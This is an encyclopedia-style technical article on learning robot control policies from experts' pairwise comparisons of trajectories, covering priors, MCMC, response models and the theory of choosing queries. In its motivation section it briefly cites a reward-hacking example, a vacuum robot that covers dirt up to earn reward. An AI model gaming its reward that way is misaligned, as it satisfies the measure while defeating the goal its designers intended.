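# Bayesian policy learning from trajectory preference queries

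## The problem and the tools it needs

Bayesian policy learning from trajectory preference queries is a method for teaching a computer program to control something, such as a robot or a simulated vehicle, by asking an expert to compare short samples of behaviour. The program makes two attempts from the same starting point, and the expert picks the better one. From the expert's answers, the program computes a probability distribution over the ways of acting that the expert may have in mind, and uses it to choose the next pair. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli presented the method in their 2012 paper *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. It belongs to preference-based reinforcement learning, which studies how machines can learn to make sequences of decisions from comparisons instead of numerical scores.

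### Why ask for comparisons

The usual way to specify what a program should do is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high total of those numbers, but if the rule is wrong, a successful search can still produce the wrong behaviour. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons why good reward functions are hard to write. First, a program may earn reward in unintended ways. A vacuum robot rewarded when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up. Second, the rewards have to both define the goal and guide the program towards it, and these two purposes can conflict. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death in cancer treatment, ought to carry an infinite penalty, but standard algorithms break on infinite values, so the designer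 has to pick an arbitrary finite one. Fourth, when a task has several aims, somebody must weigh them against each other, often without knowing the right weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) adds everyday examples, noting that nobody knows how to write "clean the table" or "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensor readings.

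An expert can instead show the program what to do. Imitation learning copies the demonstration directly, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain it. Both need someone who can perform the task with the machine, which is hard when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. The robotics paper *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) still gives this difficulty as the reason for turning to comparisons, and adds that skilled operators are scarce for some tasks.

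People may recognise a behaviour they cannot perform. Most could not steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but they can say which of two clips looks more like one. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than scores in some of their domains, and about as useful for learning. However, papers often support the more general claim, that people are better at relative judgments than absolute ones, by citing earlier papers. A comparison between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and the program may have to estimate dozens of numbers. A rating on a scale would hold more, although Wirth and colleagues doubt that experts can convey the extra reliably. The program therefore has to learn as much as it can from each answer, and most of the methods below exist for that purpose.

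### A car in a valley

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the system can be in), a set of actions, a transition rule, a distribution P₀ over starting states, and a reward function. The transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

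The mountain car is a good example because two numbers describe it completely. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and must reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the version in a widely used open-source library of test tasks, the state consists of the position x, between −1.2 and 0.6, and the velocity v, between −0.07 and 0.07. The actions are to accelerate left, to do nothing, or to accelerate right. Writing u for these as −1, 0 and +1, each time step updates the car by

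v′ = v + 0.001·u − 0.0025·cos(3x)

x′ = x + v′

The cosine term is gravity. It is strongest at x = 0, partway up the right-hand slope, where it takes 0.0025 off the velocity at every step while the engine can add back only 0.001. A car that starts from rest near x = −0.5 and holds full throttle to the right stalls well short of the flag. It has to back up the left-hand slope first and come down with speed. (Velocity has to be part of the state for this reason: at the same position, a car rolling left and a car rolling right have different futures.)

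A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually a random one: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The letter θ stands for the policy parameters, the numbers that fix those probabilities. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_K), and the probability of a particular trajectory from a given start is a product over its steps:

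P(ξ | θ, s₀) = ∏ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · P(aₜ | sₜ, θ), for t = 0 to K − 1

The first factor depends on the world and the second on the policy. The mountain car's world is deterministic, so the first factor is 1 for any trajectory that can happen. A policy that chooses left or right by tossing a fair coin therefore produces any given sequence of ten actions with probability 1 in 1,024.

The horizon is the maximum number of steps in an attempt, which Gymnasium sets at 200. The return is the total reward. In Gymnasium the car loses one point per step, so a car that reaches the flag in 120 steps has a return of −120 and one that never arrives gets −200. A policy's value is its expected return, the average over chance outcomes. Some authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but Wilson and colleagues add them up undiscounted over a fixed horizon. Their program never sees the reward and learns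 only from the expert's answers. The experimenters use the return only afterwards, to grade the result. The program needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state and run any policy for K steps, because each trajectory preference query consists of two such runs from the same state. K is normally far smaller than the horizon, which keeps the runs short enough to judge.

### The softmax policy

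Wilson and colleagues use one form of policy throughout their experiments, the softmax:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(φ(s)·θ_a) / Σ_b exp(φ(s)·θ_b)

Here φ(s) is a list of features, which are numbers computed from the state, and θ_a is a list of weights for action a, one per feature. An action's score is the sum of each feature times its weight. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all actions b turns the scores into probabilities. The paper's version of the mountain car has two actions, left and right, and eight features (x, v, x², x³, xv, x²v, x³v and v²), so the policy has sixteen parameters.

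If every weight is zero except those on v, which are w for "right" and −w for "left", the formula reduces to P(right) = 1/(1 + exp(−2wv)). When w is positive, the car tends to push in the direction it is already rolling, which adds energy on every swing, as the task requires. At a velocity of 0.02, the chance of pushing right is 51% with w = 1 and 98% with w = 100. The signs and relative sizes of the weights therefore determine which actions the policy favours, and their overall size determines how random it is.

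Adding the same list of numbers to the weights of both actions changes both scores by the same amount, so every probability stays the same. Behaviour therefore depends on the sixteen parameters only through the eight differences between the "right" and "left" weights. An expert's answers cannot distinguish two settings of θ that produce the same behaviour.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

The program does not know θ*, the parameters of the target policy that it takes the expert to have in mind. The Bayesian approach is to represent that ignorance as a probability distribution and revise it as evidence arrives. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure in four steps. One first chooses a prior, P(θ), which says how plausible each setting is before any data. Then comes a likelihood, P(D | θ), the probability of seeing data D if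 θ were the truth. One observes the data, here the expert's answers, and finally computes the posterior by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) P(θ) / ∫ P(D | θ′) P(θ′) dθ′

A toy case shows how this handles mistakes. Suppose only two policies are possible, one that rocks the car and one that always pushes right, each with prior probability 0.5. An expert with the rocking policy in mind prefers a clip of the car backing up over a clip of it straining forward with probability 0.8, and an expert with the other policy in mind does so with probability 0.2. If the expert picks the backing-up clip, the posterior for the rocking policy is 0.8. If the expert picks it again on a second query of the same kind, the posterior rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), about 0.94. A third answer the other way brings it back to 0.8, whereas a method that ruled out every policy inconsistent with any answer would have ruled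 out both.

With two candidates, the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum of two terms, but with sixteen continuous parameters it is an integral over a sixteen-dimensional space, and a grid with only ten values per parameter would have 10¹⁶ points. Conjugate pairs of prior and likelihood avoid this problem because the posterior keeps the same form as the prior and only a few numbers change. A likelihood that depends on what a policy does in a simulator does not belong to such a pair. Markov chain Monte Carlo instead draws samples from the posterior with a guided random walk. From the current θ, the algorithm proposes a nearby θ′ and compares their posterior densities. It always moves if θ′ is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the density at θ′ to the density at θ. The unknown denominator is the same for both, so it cancels out of the ratio and the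 algorithm never has to compute it. After enough steps, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so an average over the visited points approximates an integral over the posterior. Wilson and colleagues use a variant, Hybrid Monte Carlo, that follows the slope of the log posterior so that the walk wanders less. The drawbacks are the amount of computation, since every step evaluates the likelihood again, and the chance that the walk settles around one peak of the posterior and misses another.

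### From a margin to an answer

The likelihood still needs a response model, which gives the probability that the expert picks the first trajectory. Common response models take a single input, the preference margin z, which is how much better the first trajectory is than the second under a candidate θ. The 2012 method computes z from how closely each trajectory resembles what the candidate policy would have done.

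The probit model supposes that the expert perceives the difference between the two trajectories with some random error, and that the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the true difference is m, the expert picks the first trajectory whenever m exceeds the error. This happens with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Setting z = m/σ gives

P(first preferred | z) = Φ(z) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−u²/2) du, integrated from −∞ to z

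The logit model uses the logistic curve instead:

P(first preferred | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logit model appears more often in another form, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), for instance, gives the probability of preferring fragment a to fragment b as exp(R_a) / (exp(R_a) + exp(R_b)), where R is a fragment's total reward. Dividing top and bottom by exp(R_a) gives the logistic curve with z = R_a − R_b. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

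The correct answer, in this setting, is the one that the margin favours. Its probability under each curve is:

| Margin z | Probit | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.881 |

At zero margin the expert guesses at random under both models, and errors become less likely as the margin grows. Most of the difference between the columns is one of scale, since multiplying the logit margin by about 1.7 makes the two curves nearly coincide over the range in the table. They differ more at larger margins. At a probit margin of 4, the chance of a wrong answer is about 3 in 100,000, compared with about 1 in 900 on the rescaled logit curve. An expert's mistake on an obvious comparison therefore counts much more heavily against the true θ* under the probit model.

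### What the program is uncertain about

Wirth and colleagues distinguish three things a program can learn from comparisons: a policy, a utility function, or the preference relation itself. A utility function gives a numerical score to trajectories or to single states and actions, and the program then searches for a policy that scores well. A model of the preference relation predicts which of two actions the expert would prefer in a given state. The program can hold beliefs about any of the three. For the mountain car, a belief about the policy might be that the weight on velocity for "right" is probably large and positive. A belief about utility might be that speed at the bottom of the valley is worth more than a little extra height. A belief about the preference relation might be that the expert would probably prefer pushing left to pushing right when the car is rolling left.

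A utility function can score new trajectories without further questions to the expert, and one that scores single states and actions can carry over to a related task. But turning it into behaviour takes another round of reinforcement learning, and any error in the function passes into the result. A preference relation over actions gives a policy almost at once, by a vote among the pairwise predictions in each state. However, somebody must judge single actions, and doing that well requires knowing how things will turn out many steps later. Learning the policy directly needs no separate optimisation at the end, but somebody has to choose the family of policies in advance.

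Most current work learns a reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) even defines preference-based reinforcement learning as learning reward functions from human preferences, which doesn't fit the 2012 method well. In that method, Wilson and colleagues learned a policy instead, and their posterior is a distribution over its parameters, θ. The two approaches overlap, because any fixed θ also gives a way to score trajectories by how close they are to what that policy would do. Christiano and colleagues describe the 2012 method as assuming exactly such a reward. But a posterior over θ covers only the policies that the softmax formula can express with the chosen features. If the expert's ideal driver reacts to something that the eight polynomial terms cannot capture, no setting of θ is correct, and more queries will only bring the program closer to the best policy the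 formula can express.

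## Up to 2011: beliefs about policies, and proofs about choosing questions

Most of the ideas that Wilson and colleagues combined in 2012 already existed. Some researchers had computed posteriors over policy parameters, but they used a reward function as evidence instead of an expert's answers. Others had learned from comparisons, though between fixed items such as images. Statisticians and learning theorists had proved when a program can choose its questions well, but most of their proofs assumed that every answer is correct.

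### Reward in place of data

Hoffman, Doucet and colleagues (2007), in *Trans-dimensional MCMC for Bayesian Policy Learning*, used sampling to search for a good policy. They put a vague prior on the policy parameters and defined an artificial posterior proportional to the prior times the policy's value:

p(θ) ∝ V(θ) · prior(θ)

There are no observations at this point. The value V(θ) takes the place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so a Markov chain Monte Carlo walk spends more time among policies with higher values.

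V(θ) is an average over infinitely long futures, with rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, and a sampler cannot work with that directly. Hoffman and colleagues therefore rewrote it using runs of random length. A length k is drawn with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), the policy runs for k steps, and only the last reward counts. The average of that reward, divided by 1 − γ, equals the discounted value. With γ = 0.9, the runs last ten steps on average, and the value is ten times the average final reward. Each point of the walk then consists of a θ, a length and a trajectory of that length, with a density proportional to the final reward. Because the trajectories differ in length, the walk needs moves that insert or delete a state, called reversible jumps. To decide whether to accept a move, the algorithm has to evaluate the probability of individual transitions, which requires a model of the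 world and not only a simulator.

In the small test problem, an agent walks across a plane in a direction θ, starting near the origin, and earns reward near the point (1, 1), so the best direction is π/4. The sampler found this direction with fewer calls to the transition model than PEGASUS, an established policy search method. Hoffman and colleagues call these results preliminary, and a policy with one parameter is much simpler than one with sixteen. A follow-up, *New inference strategies for solving Markov Decision Processes using reversible jump MCMC* (Hoffman, Kueck and colleagues, 2012), proposed changes for higher dimensions. One was a target distribution that uses more of the reward along each trajectory. Another broke the strong correlation between θ and the sampled trajectories, which had slowed the sampler.

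In *Bayesian Policy Search with Policy Priors*, Wingate, Goodman and colleagues (2011) replaced V with exp(V) and put most of their effort into the prior. Their algorithm proposes a changed policy, estimates its value from simulated runs, and accepts or rejects it by the usual Monte Carlo rule. At the end it returns the best policy it visited. In one maze, the prior gave every state the same bias towards certain actions. A bias towards north sped up the search, while a bias towards south ruined it. When the sampler learned the bias along with the policy, it did almost as well as with the hand-picked northward bias.

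In a second maze, the guiding reward stopped halfway to the goal. Policies made of single steps stalled where the guidance ended, while policies that could reuse multi-step moves learned in the first half consistently reached the goal. When the guidance continued all the way, the multi-step moves slightly hurt performance. A good prior substituted for a great deal of evidence here, which matters when learning from an expert, because answers to a few dozen questions provide very little evidence.

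"Posterior" is a loose word for both distributions, because their width depends on the units of reward rather than on how uncertain anyone is. Under the exponential version, a mountain-car policy with a value of −120 has e⁸⁰ times the density of one with −200, given equal priors. If the designer counted time in hundreds of steps, the ratio would be about 2.2. The version of Hoffman and colleagues needs positive rewards, so Gymnasium's −1 per step would not work without a shift, and the size of the shift would also change the distribution. An expert's answers, by contrast, are real data, so a response model that fits them badly can be detected by its poor predictions of later answers.

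### A hidden utility behind the comparisons

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, learned from comparisons between items and did not model policies. They assume that each item x has a hidden utility f(x), and that people tend to prefer the item with the higher utility. Their prior over f is a Gaussian process, under which the utilities of any finite set of items are jointly normal and similar items tend to have similar utilities. In their simplest version, the covariance between the utilities of two items is exp(−κ/2 · |x − x′|²), where κ sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. An answer about one item therefore also changes the estimates for similar items.

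The response model is the probit. Each item's utility carries its own normal error with standard deviation σ, and the difference between two such errors has standard deviation √2·σ, so the preference margin is

z = (f(v) − f(u)) / (√2·σ)

and the probability that the person prefers v is Φ(z). With this likelihood the posterior has no closed form. Chu and Ghahramani find its peak and fit a normal distribution there, a shortcut known as the Laplace approximation. They prove that finding the peak is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck on a lesser one. A posterior over policy parameters generally has no such guarantee.

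The prediction for a new pair r and s also takes account of what the program has not yet learned:

P(r preferred to s | D) = Φ((μ_r − μ_s) / σ*)

Here μ_r and μ_s are the estimated utilities, and σ*² is the noise variance plus the posterior variance of the utility difference. Suppose the estimated difference and the noise variance are both 1. With no posterior variance, the predicted probability of r is 0.84. With a posterior variance of 3, σ* is 2 and the probability falls to 0.69.

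On five benchmark datasets, Chu and Ghahramani's method made fewer wrong predictions than a support vector machine, and the difference was statistically significant on three. In predicting the relative speed of computers, its error rate was 12.1%, against 15.3% for the support vector machine. The comparisons were derived from numerical target values, so the test did not include the inconsistency of real people's choices. The method's computation grows with the cube of the number of distinct items and hardly at all with the number of comparisons. It is therefore better suited to a catalogue whose items people compare many times than to trajectory preference queries, each of which usually adds two new items. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) still builds on the approach, with a general framework that also covers people with several conflicting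 utilities.

Chu and Ghahramani left the choice of questions to future work and suggested picking the pair with the highest expected information gain. Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh (2007), in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, took the same model and argued for a different rule. A digital artist who wants a certain metallic surface does not need the program to know how much she dislikes every other surface. The program should learn the utility well near its maximum and can stay ignorant elsewhere. They chose the next item by its expected improvement over the best estimate so far:

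EI(x) = (μ(x) − μ_max)·Φ(d) + s(x)·φ(d), with d = (μ(x) − μ_max) / s(x)

Here μ(x) and s(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted utility, and φ is the normal density. An item scores well if its estimate is high or if it is very uncertain. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, which is the form for finding a minimum.)

Five people used the resulting tool to find a target image among 38 rendered materials, picking the closer of two images each time. They needed 8.6 clicks on average with expected improvement, 17.9 when the program always showed the item it was most uncertain about, and 18.4 when a randomised design spread the items evenly. Expected improvement also did better on simulated functions of two and four variables, but with six variables neither method got close to the maximum in 50 queries. The 2012 mountain-car policy has more than twice as many parameters,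 and a person would get tired of answering well before covering a space of that size.

### Preferences inferred from behaviour

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treated inverse reinforcement learning as a form of preference elicitation, with demonstrations as the evidence. Preference elicitation is the statistical problem of finding out what somebody prefers and by how much. In their model, a person has a reward function drawn from a prior, and a policy drawn from a second prior that depends on the reward function. The program computes a joint posterior over the reward function and the policy from the observed states and actions.

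Their experiments link policy to reward by a softmax:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(η · Q*(s, a))

Q*(s, a) is the highest expected future reward after taking action a in state s, and η sets how reliably the person picks the better action. η is also unknown, so it has its own prior. The sampler draws a candidate reward function and a candidate η, solves the decision process to get Q*, and then accepts or rejects the candidate according to how well the resulting policy explains the demonstration. Solving a decision process for every candidate takes a lot of computation and requires known transition probabilities.

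Because the model allows for the demonstrator's mistakes, the learned policy can be better than the demonstration. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other and η is 1, the person takes the better action 73% of the time. A program that copies the person will do the same, but one that infers the reward can always choose the better action. In random decision processes and random mazes, over 100 runs each, the main sampler's policies consistently beat the demonstrator's, while those of three earlier methods did not. It helped that the demonstrator followed a softmax policy, as the model assumes. Reviewers also questioned the loss measure, which weighs all states equally. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis replied that, on closer inspection, their policies dominated the others.

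Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis infer a joint posterior over rewards and policies, which is more ambitious than the 2012 posterior over θ alone. But their program learns from a recorded demonstration and makes no queries. They explicitly leave choosing queries to later work.

### Lindley's measure

The theory of choosing questions is much older than any of these papers. Dennis Lindley's 1956 paper *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* proposed to value an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p·log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. For a query q and the answers so far, D, the expected gain is

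gain(q) = H(θ | D) − E[H(θ | D, answer)]

The same quantity has a second form that is much easier to compute when θ has many dimensions and the answer is one of two:

gain(q) = H(answer | D) − E[H(answer | θ)]

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is to the program now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be to somebody who knew θ, because of noise in the expert's answers. A good question has an answer that is hard for the program to predict but clear to the expert.

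In the toy mountain car example, with two equally likely policies and an expert who errs a fifth of the time, the program assigns each answer a probability of one half, so the first term is 1 bit. The noise accounts for 0.72 bits, so the question is expected to provide 0.28 bits of information. If the expert picks the backing-up clip, the next question of the same kind is expected to provide only 0.18 bits.

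Lindley proved that the expected gain is never negative. A single surprising answer can still leave the program less certain, for example by bringing the probability from 0.8 back to 0.5. He also proved that two experiments whose results are independent given θ never provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone. Cutting uncertainty from ten bits (1,024 equally likely policies) to one bit therefore takes at least nine perfectly reliable answers, or at least 33 from an expert who errs a fifth of the time.

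Lindley's measure scores only the next question, and it counts a bit of information about a difference that hardly affects behaviour the same as a bit about one that determines success. It also doesn't guarantee that a program that always asks the highest-scoring question will do well over a long series.

### Query by committee

In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee, which avoids the calculation. It draws two hypotheses at random from those that still fit the data and asks about an input only if the two disagree on it. Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby analysed the method in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (1997), and their theorem is the best-known guarantee in this area.

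The program receives a stream of inputs from a fixed distribution and must learn a yes-or-no rule for labelling them. It is given the prior from which the rule was drawn. The answers contain no errors, so each one eliminates every hypothesis that disagrees with it. The theorem also requires the expected information in the queries to stay above a fixed amount g, however much the program has already learned. Under these conditions, the number of queries needed to reach an error of ε grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so the error falls exponentially with the number of queries.

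In the proof, each query gives at least g bits of information on average, but the labels of m inputs can hold only about d·log m bits in total. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family of rules can label in every possible way. So the program can make only about (d/g)·log m queries among m inputs. Eventually it goes through a long run of inputs without making a query, which means that two randomly drawn hypotheses almost always agree.

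For a rule with one unknown threshold between 0 and 1, labels for ten random inputs leave an interval of uncertainty about 0.17 wide on average. A committee query shrinks the interval to 60% of its width on average, so ten of them leave about 0.006. But as the interval narrows, the program has to check more inputs to find each query. At a width of 0.006, the committee disagrees on only about one random input in 500. Checking that many is easy if inputs take almost no computation to generate, and harder if each one is a pair of simulated runs.

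The result depends on the condition on g, which can fail. Suppose each of 1,000 hypotheses answers yes to one input and no to all the others, and no two say yes to the same input. Any question yields about 0.01 bits at first, and finding the right hypothesis takes about 500 questions on average, however they are chosen. Freund and colleagues proved that the condition holds for dividing lines through the origin (and their equivalents in higher dimensions) when the inputs and the prior are both uniform. Nobody had proved it for policies and pairs of trajectories when Wilson and colleagues adapted the committee idea for one of their two rules for choosing questions.

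### When greed is nearly optimal

A greedy rule always asks the best next question, so it can miss good combinations. The loss is limited if questions have diminishing returns. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2011) gives a guarantee of this kind for questions that depend on earlier answers. Progress is measured by some function, such as the prior probability of the hypotheses eliminated so far, and it is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a given question never rises as more answers come in. If the expected benefit is also never negative, k greedy questions achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the expected progress of the best plan with k questions. Asking 2k greedy questions raises the guarantee to 86% of the progress of that same k-question plan.

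With error-free answers, the eliminated probability satisfies the condition, and the reason takes only a line. Suppose a question splits the surviving hypotheses into two groups with prior probabilities a and b. The answer eliminates b with probability a/(a + b) and a with probability b/(a + b), so the expected elimination is

2ab / (a + b)

This expression rises with a and with b. Later answers can only shrink the two groups, so they can never raise a question's value. For a given number of survivors, the expression is largest when a = b, so the greedy rule picks the question that comes closest to halving them. With two possible answers and no noise, the greedy rule under Lindley's measure picks the same questions.

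Finding the right hypothesis takes more than eliminating 63% of the probability, so a second kind of bound covers the average number of questions until only one hypothesis is left. Dasgupta proved in 2004 that greedy halving needs at most 4·ln(1/p_min) times as many questions on average as the best plan, where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses that factor is about 28, though halving usually does far better in practice. Golovin and Krause derived a logarithmic factor for a wider class of problems. Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in that proof in 2017, and the corrected paper has the square of the logarithm instead.

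All of these bounds are relative to the best plan that the available questions allow. For the 1,000 hypotheses with one yes each, greedy selection is as good as any other method but still needs hundreds of questions.

### What noise does to the guarantees

The committee theorem and the halving argument both rely on eliminating hypotheses that contradict the expert's answers, which is no longer safe once the expert can be wrong. One repair is to define a hypothesis as a policy together with a complete list of the questions the expert will get wrong. Each hypothesis then determines every answer, so halving can be used again. But Golovin, Krause and Ray showed in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) that halving can perform very badly on these hypotheses.

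Trajectory queries illustrate the reason. When an expert compares two nearly identical clips, the answer is random, so it eliminates half of the combined hypotheses, the best possible result under a halving rule. But the answer gives information only about the expert's mistakes, not the policy, so a program that follows this rule would seek out the least useful comparisons.

Lindley's measure does not have this fault, since its second term subtracts the noise. However, it lacks diminishing returns. In the toy case, with the rocking policy at a probability of 0.9, a question is worth 0.10 bits. If the expert's answer goes against the rocking policy, the probability falls to 0.69 and the next question of the same kind is worth 0.24 bits. The proof of the 63% guarantee therefore doesn't apply to it.

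Greedy information gain can also fail when mistakes are related to each other. Suppose the program must decide which of two policies is right. The answer to question A is a fair coin toss. The answer to question B matches that toss if the first policy is right and is its opposite if the second one is. Neither answer alone gives any information about which policy is right, but the two together identify it. A greedy program will never ask either question while it has others whose answers are right 60% of the time, and it will need about 60 of those to be 99% sure. This particular failure can't happen if the expert's mistakes are independent from one question to the next, as most response models assume.

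Golovin, Krause and Ray proposed a different greedy rule, called EC². It groups the complete patterns of answers by the conclusion they lead to, and connects every two patterns that lead to different conclusions. The weight of each connection is the product of the two patterns' probabilities. The rule asks the question that is expected to remove the most weight, so telling apart two patterns that lead to the same conclusion doesn't count as progress. This measure of progress is adaptive submodular, and it gave the first guarantee for Bayesian question choice with noisy answers.

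Their guarantee is informative only when the noise allows few patterns of answers, for instance when the expert makes at most a handful of mistakes. The factor they proved is 2·ln(1/p_min) + 1, where p_min is now the probability of the rarest pattern of answers, and their proof relied on the theorem that later needed correcting. If every combination of answers to T questions is possible, there are 2^T patterns, and p_min is at most 2^−T. The factor is then larger than T, and any rule that never repeats a question meets such a bound. The model also assumes that an expert who gets a question wrong would get it wrong again. Chen, Hassani, Karbasi and Krause showed in 2015 that greedily maximizing plain information gain is close to optimal under this kind of repeating noise, provided that the noise is not too strong.

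### Valuing a question by the decision that follows

A program could also score a question by how much it should improve the program's final choice, rather than by how many bits of information it yields. This is usually called the expected value of information, and it takes a lot of computation because the program has to work out the best choice after every possible answer to every possible question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut for queries in which a user picks her favourite from a set. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) summarises the argument and describes two ways to value a set S.

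The expected utility of selection treats S as a shortlist. The user picks an item and gets it:

EUS(S) = Σ P(x chosen from S) · EU(x | x chosen)

The expected posterior utility treats S as a question. The user picks an item, the program updates its beliefs, and then it recommends the best of all available options, which may be outside S:

EPU(S) = Σ P(x chosen from S) · max over y of EU(y | x chosen)

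Both sums run over the items x in S, and EU is expected utility under the current beliefs. After every answer, the best option overall is at least as good as the chosen one, so EPU(S) ≥ EUS(S) for any response model.

Suppose a customer cares either about speed or about comfort, with equal probability. A sports car is worth 10 to her if she cares about speed and 0 otherwise, a limousine is worth 10 if she cares about comfort and 0 otherwise, and a saloon is worth 7 either way. If the program can't ask questions, it should recommend the saloon. As a shortlist, the sports car and the saloon have an expected utility of 8.5. As a question, the same pair is worth 10, because a customer who chooses the saloon must want comfort, and the program can then offer her the limousine. The sports car and the limousine are worth 10 both as a shortlist and as a question.

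The best shortlist in this example is also a best question, and Viappiani and Boutilier prove that this always holds when answers are error-free. They take any set and replace each item with the best recommendation given that the user chose that item. They show that the new set's value as a shortlist is at least the old set's value as a question. In the example, this step turns the sports car and saloon into the sports car and limousine. The best question therefore cannot be worth more than the best shortlist, so the program can search for the shortlist instead, which is much easier. With 506 options, an exact search for the best question took two weeks, an exact search for the best shortlist took two days, and repeating the replacement step until nothing changed took 0.05 seconds.

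Some of this still holds when the user makes errors. If the probability of an error is fixed, the theorem holds for sets of at most a given size. But if the customer chooses wrongly 40% of the time between the sports car and the limousine, whichever she picks is then worth 6. The program will recommend the saloon anyway, so the question has no value, although Lindley's measure gives it 0.03 bits. Under the logit model, the best shortlist is only a nearly optimal question. The loss is small because users err mostly when the difference in utility is small, and then an error matters little. For a pair whose utilities differ by δ, the expected loss is δ/(1 + exp(γδ)), where γ sets how consistent the user is, and it never exceeds about 0.28/γ.

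The theorem also requires the options in a question to be the same kind of thing as the recommendation, as when a car buyer compares cars and then gets a car. In trajectory preference queries, the expert compares short clips but the program has to deliver a policy, so the clips are not possible recommendations. Like Lindley's measure, the theorem covers only the next question. Bounds on what a policy learner loses over a whole series of queries came later.

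### Which result needs which assumption

The 2012 method satisfies none of the four assumptions exactly, because its expert makes mistakes, θ is continuous, and the program generates its own candidate pairs and approximates the posterior by sampling.

| Result | Noise-free answers | Finite set of hypotheses | Given pool of questions | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindley: expected gain is never negative | No | No | No | Yes |
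| Freund and colleagues: error falls exponentially | Yes | No, but finite VC dimension | No, a stream of inputs from a fixed distribution | Yes, through exact random draws |
| Golovin and Krause: greedy achieves 63% of the best progress | Only for measures that need it, such as eliminated probability | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nearly greedy choices weaken the bound only gradually |
| Dasgupta: bound on the number of questions for greedy halving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
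| Golovin, Krause and Ray: bound for EC² | No, but a known noise model and the same answer on a repeat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Viappiani and Boutilier: EPU ≥ EUS | No | No | Yes, a fixed set of options | Yes |
| Viappiani and Boutilier: the best shortlist is a best question | Yes, or a fixed error rate; nearly true for logit | No | Yes, a fixed set of options | Yes |

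## 2012: a posterior over the expert's target policy

Wilson and colleagues inferred the target policy's sixteen or a hundred unknown parameters from an expert's judgments about which of two clips looks better. They measured how far each clip lies from what the target policy would have done from the same start state, and assumed that the expert tends to pick the closer clip. The most similar earlier method, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), also showed trajectories to an expert. According to Wilson and colleagues, it needed trajectories long enough to show how often a policy visits each region of the state space, and an expert who already knew how well the demonstrated policies perform. Using short clips that start from the same state avoids both requirements.

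### The prior

Before any answer arrives, every parameter has its own normal distribution, independent of the others:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−Σ (θ_i − μ)² / (2σ²))

In all four tasks Wilson and colleagues set μ = 0 and σ² = 2, so a typical weight lies within about 1.4 of zero. Small weights make a softmax policy more random, so this prior favours random policies over nearly deterministic ones.

How strongly the prior favours weights near zero depends on the scale of the features. Speeds in Gymnasium's mountain car are so low that the rocking policy needs weights of 100 and −100 on velocity to be decisive, and the prior density there is e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times smaller than at zero. A policy that tosses a fair coin gives either answer a probability of about one half, so a single answer can at most double the odds of the rocking policy against it. More than 7,000 answers would have to favour the rocking policy before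 its posterior density matched that of the coin-tossing policy. Wilson and colleagues learned this task with far fewer, so presumably their features had a larger scale or their target policy climbed the hill with much smaller weights. They don't report which. Anyone who reuses σ² = 2 should first rescale the features to a range near 1.

### From distance to margin

The distance between two trajectories is a sum over time steps:

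f(ξ, ξ′) = Σ ( ‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖ + ‖aₜ − a′ₜ‖ )

States and actions are vectors, and the double bars denote the Euclidean length of their difference. The model would work with other step distances, but all the experiments use this one.

A random policy behaves differently on each run, so there is no single target trajectory to compare a clip with. Wilson and colleagues therefore take an average. If ξ* is a K-step run of policy θ from the start state of ξ, then

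d(ξ, θ) = E[f(ξ, ξ*)]

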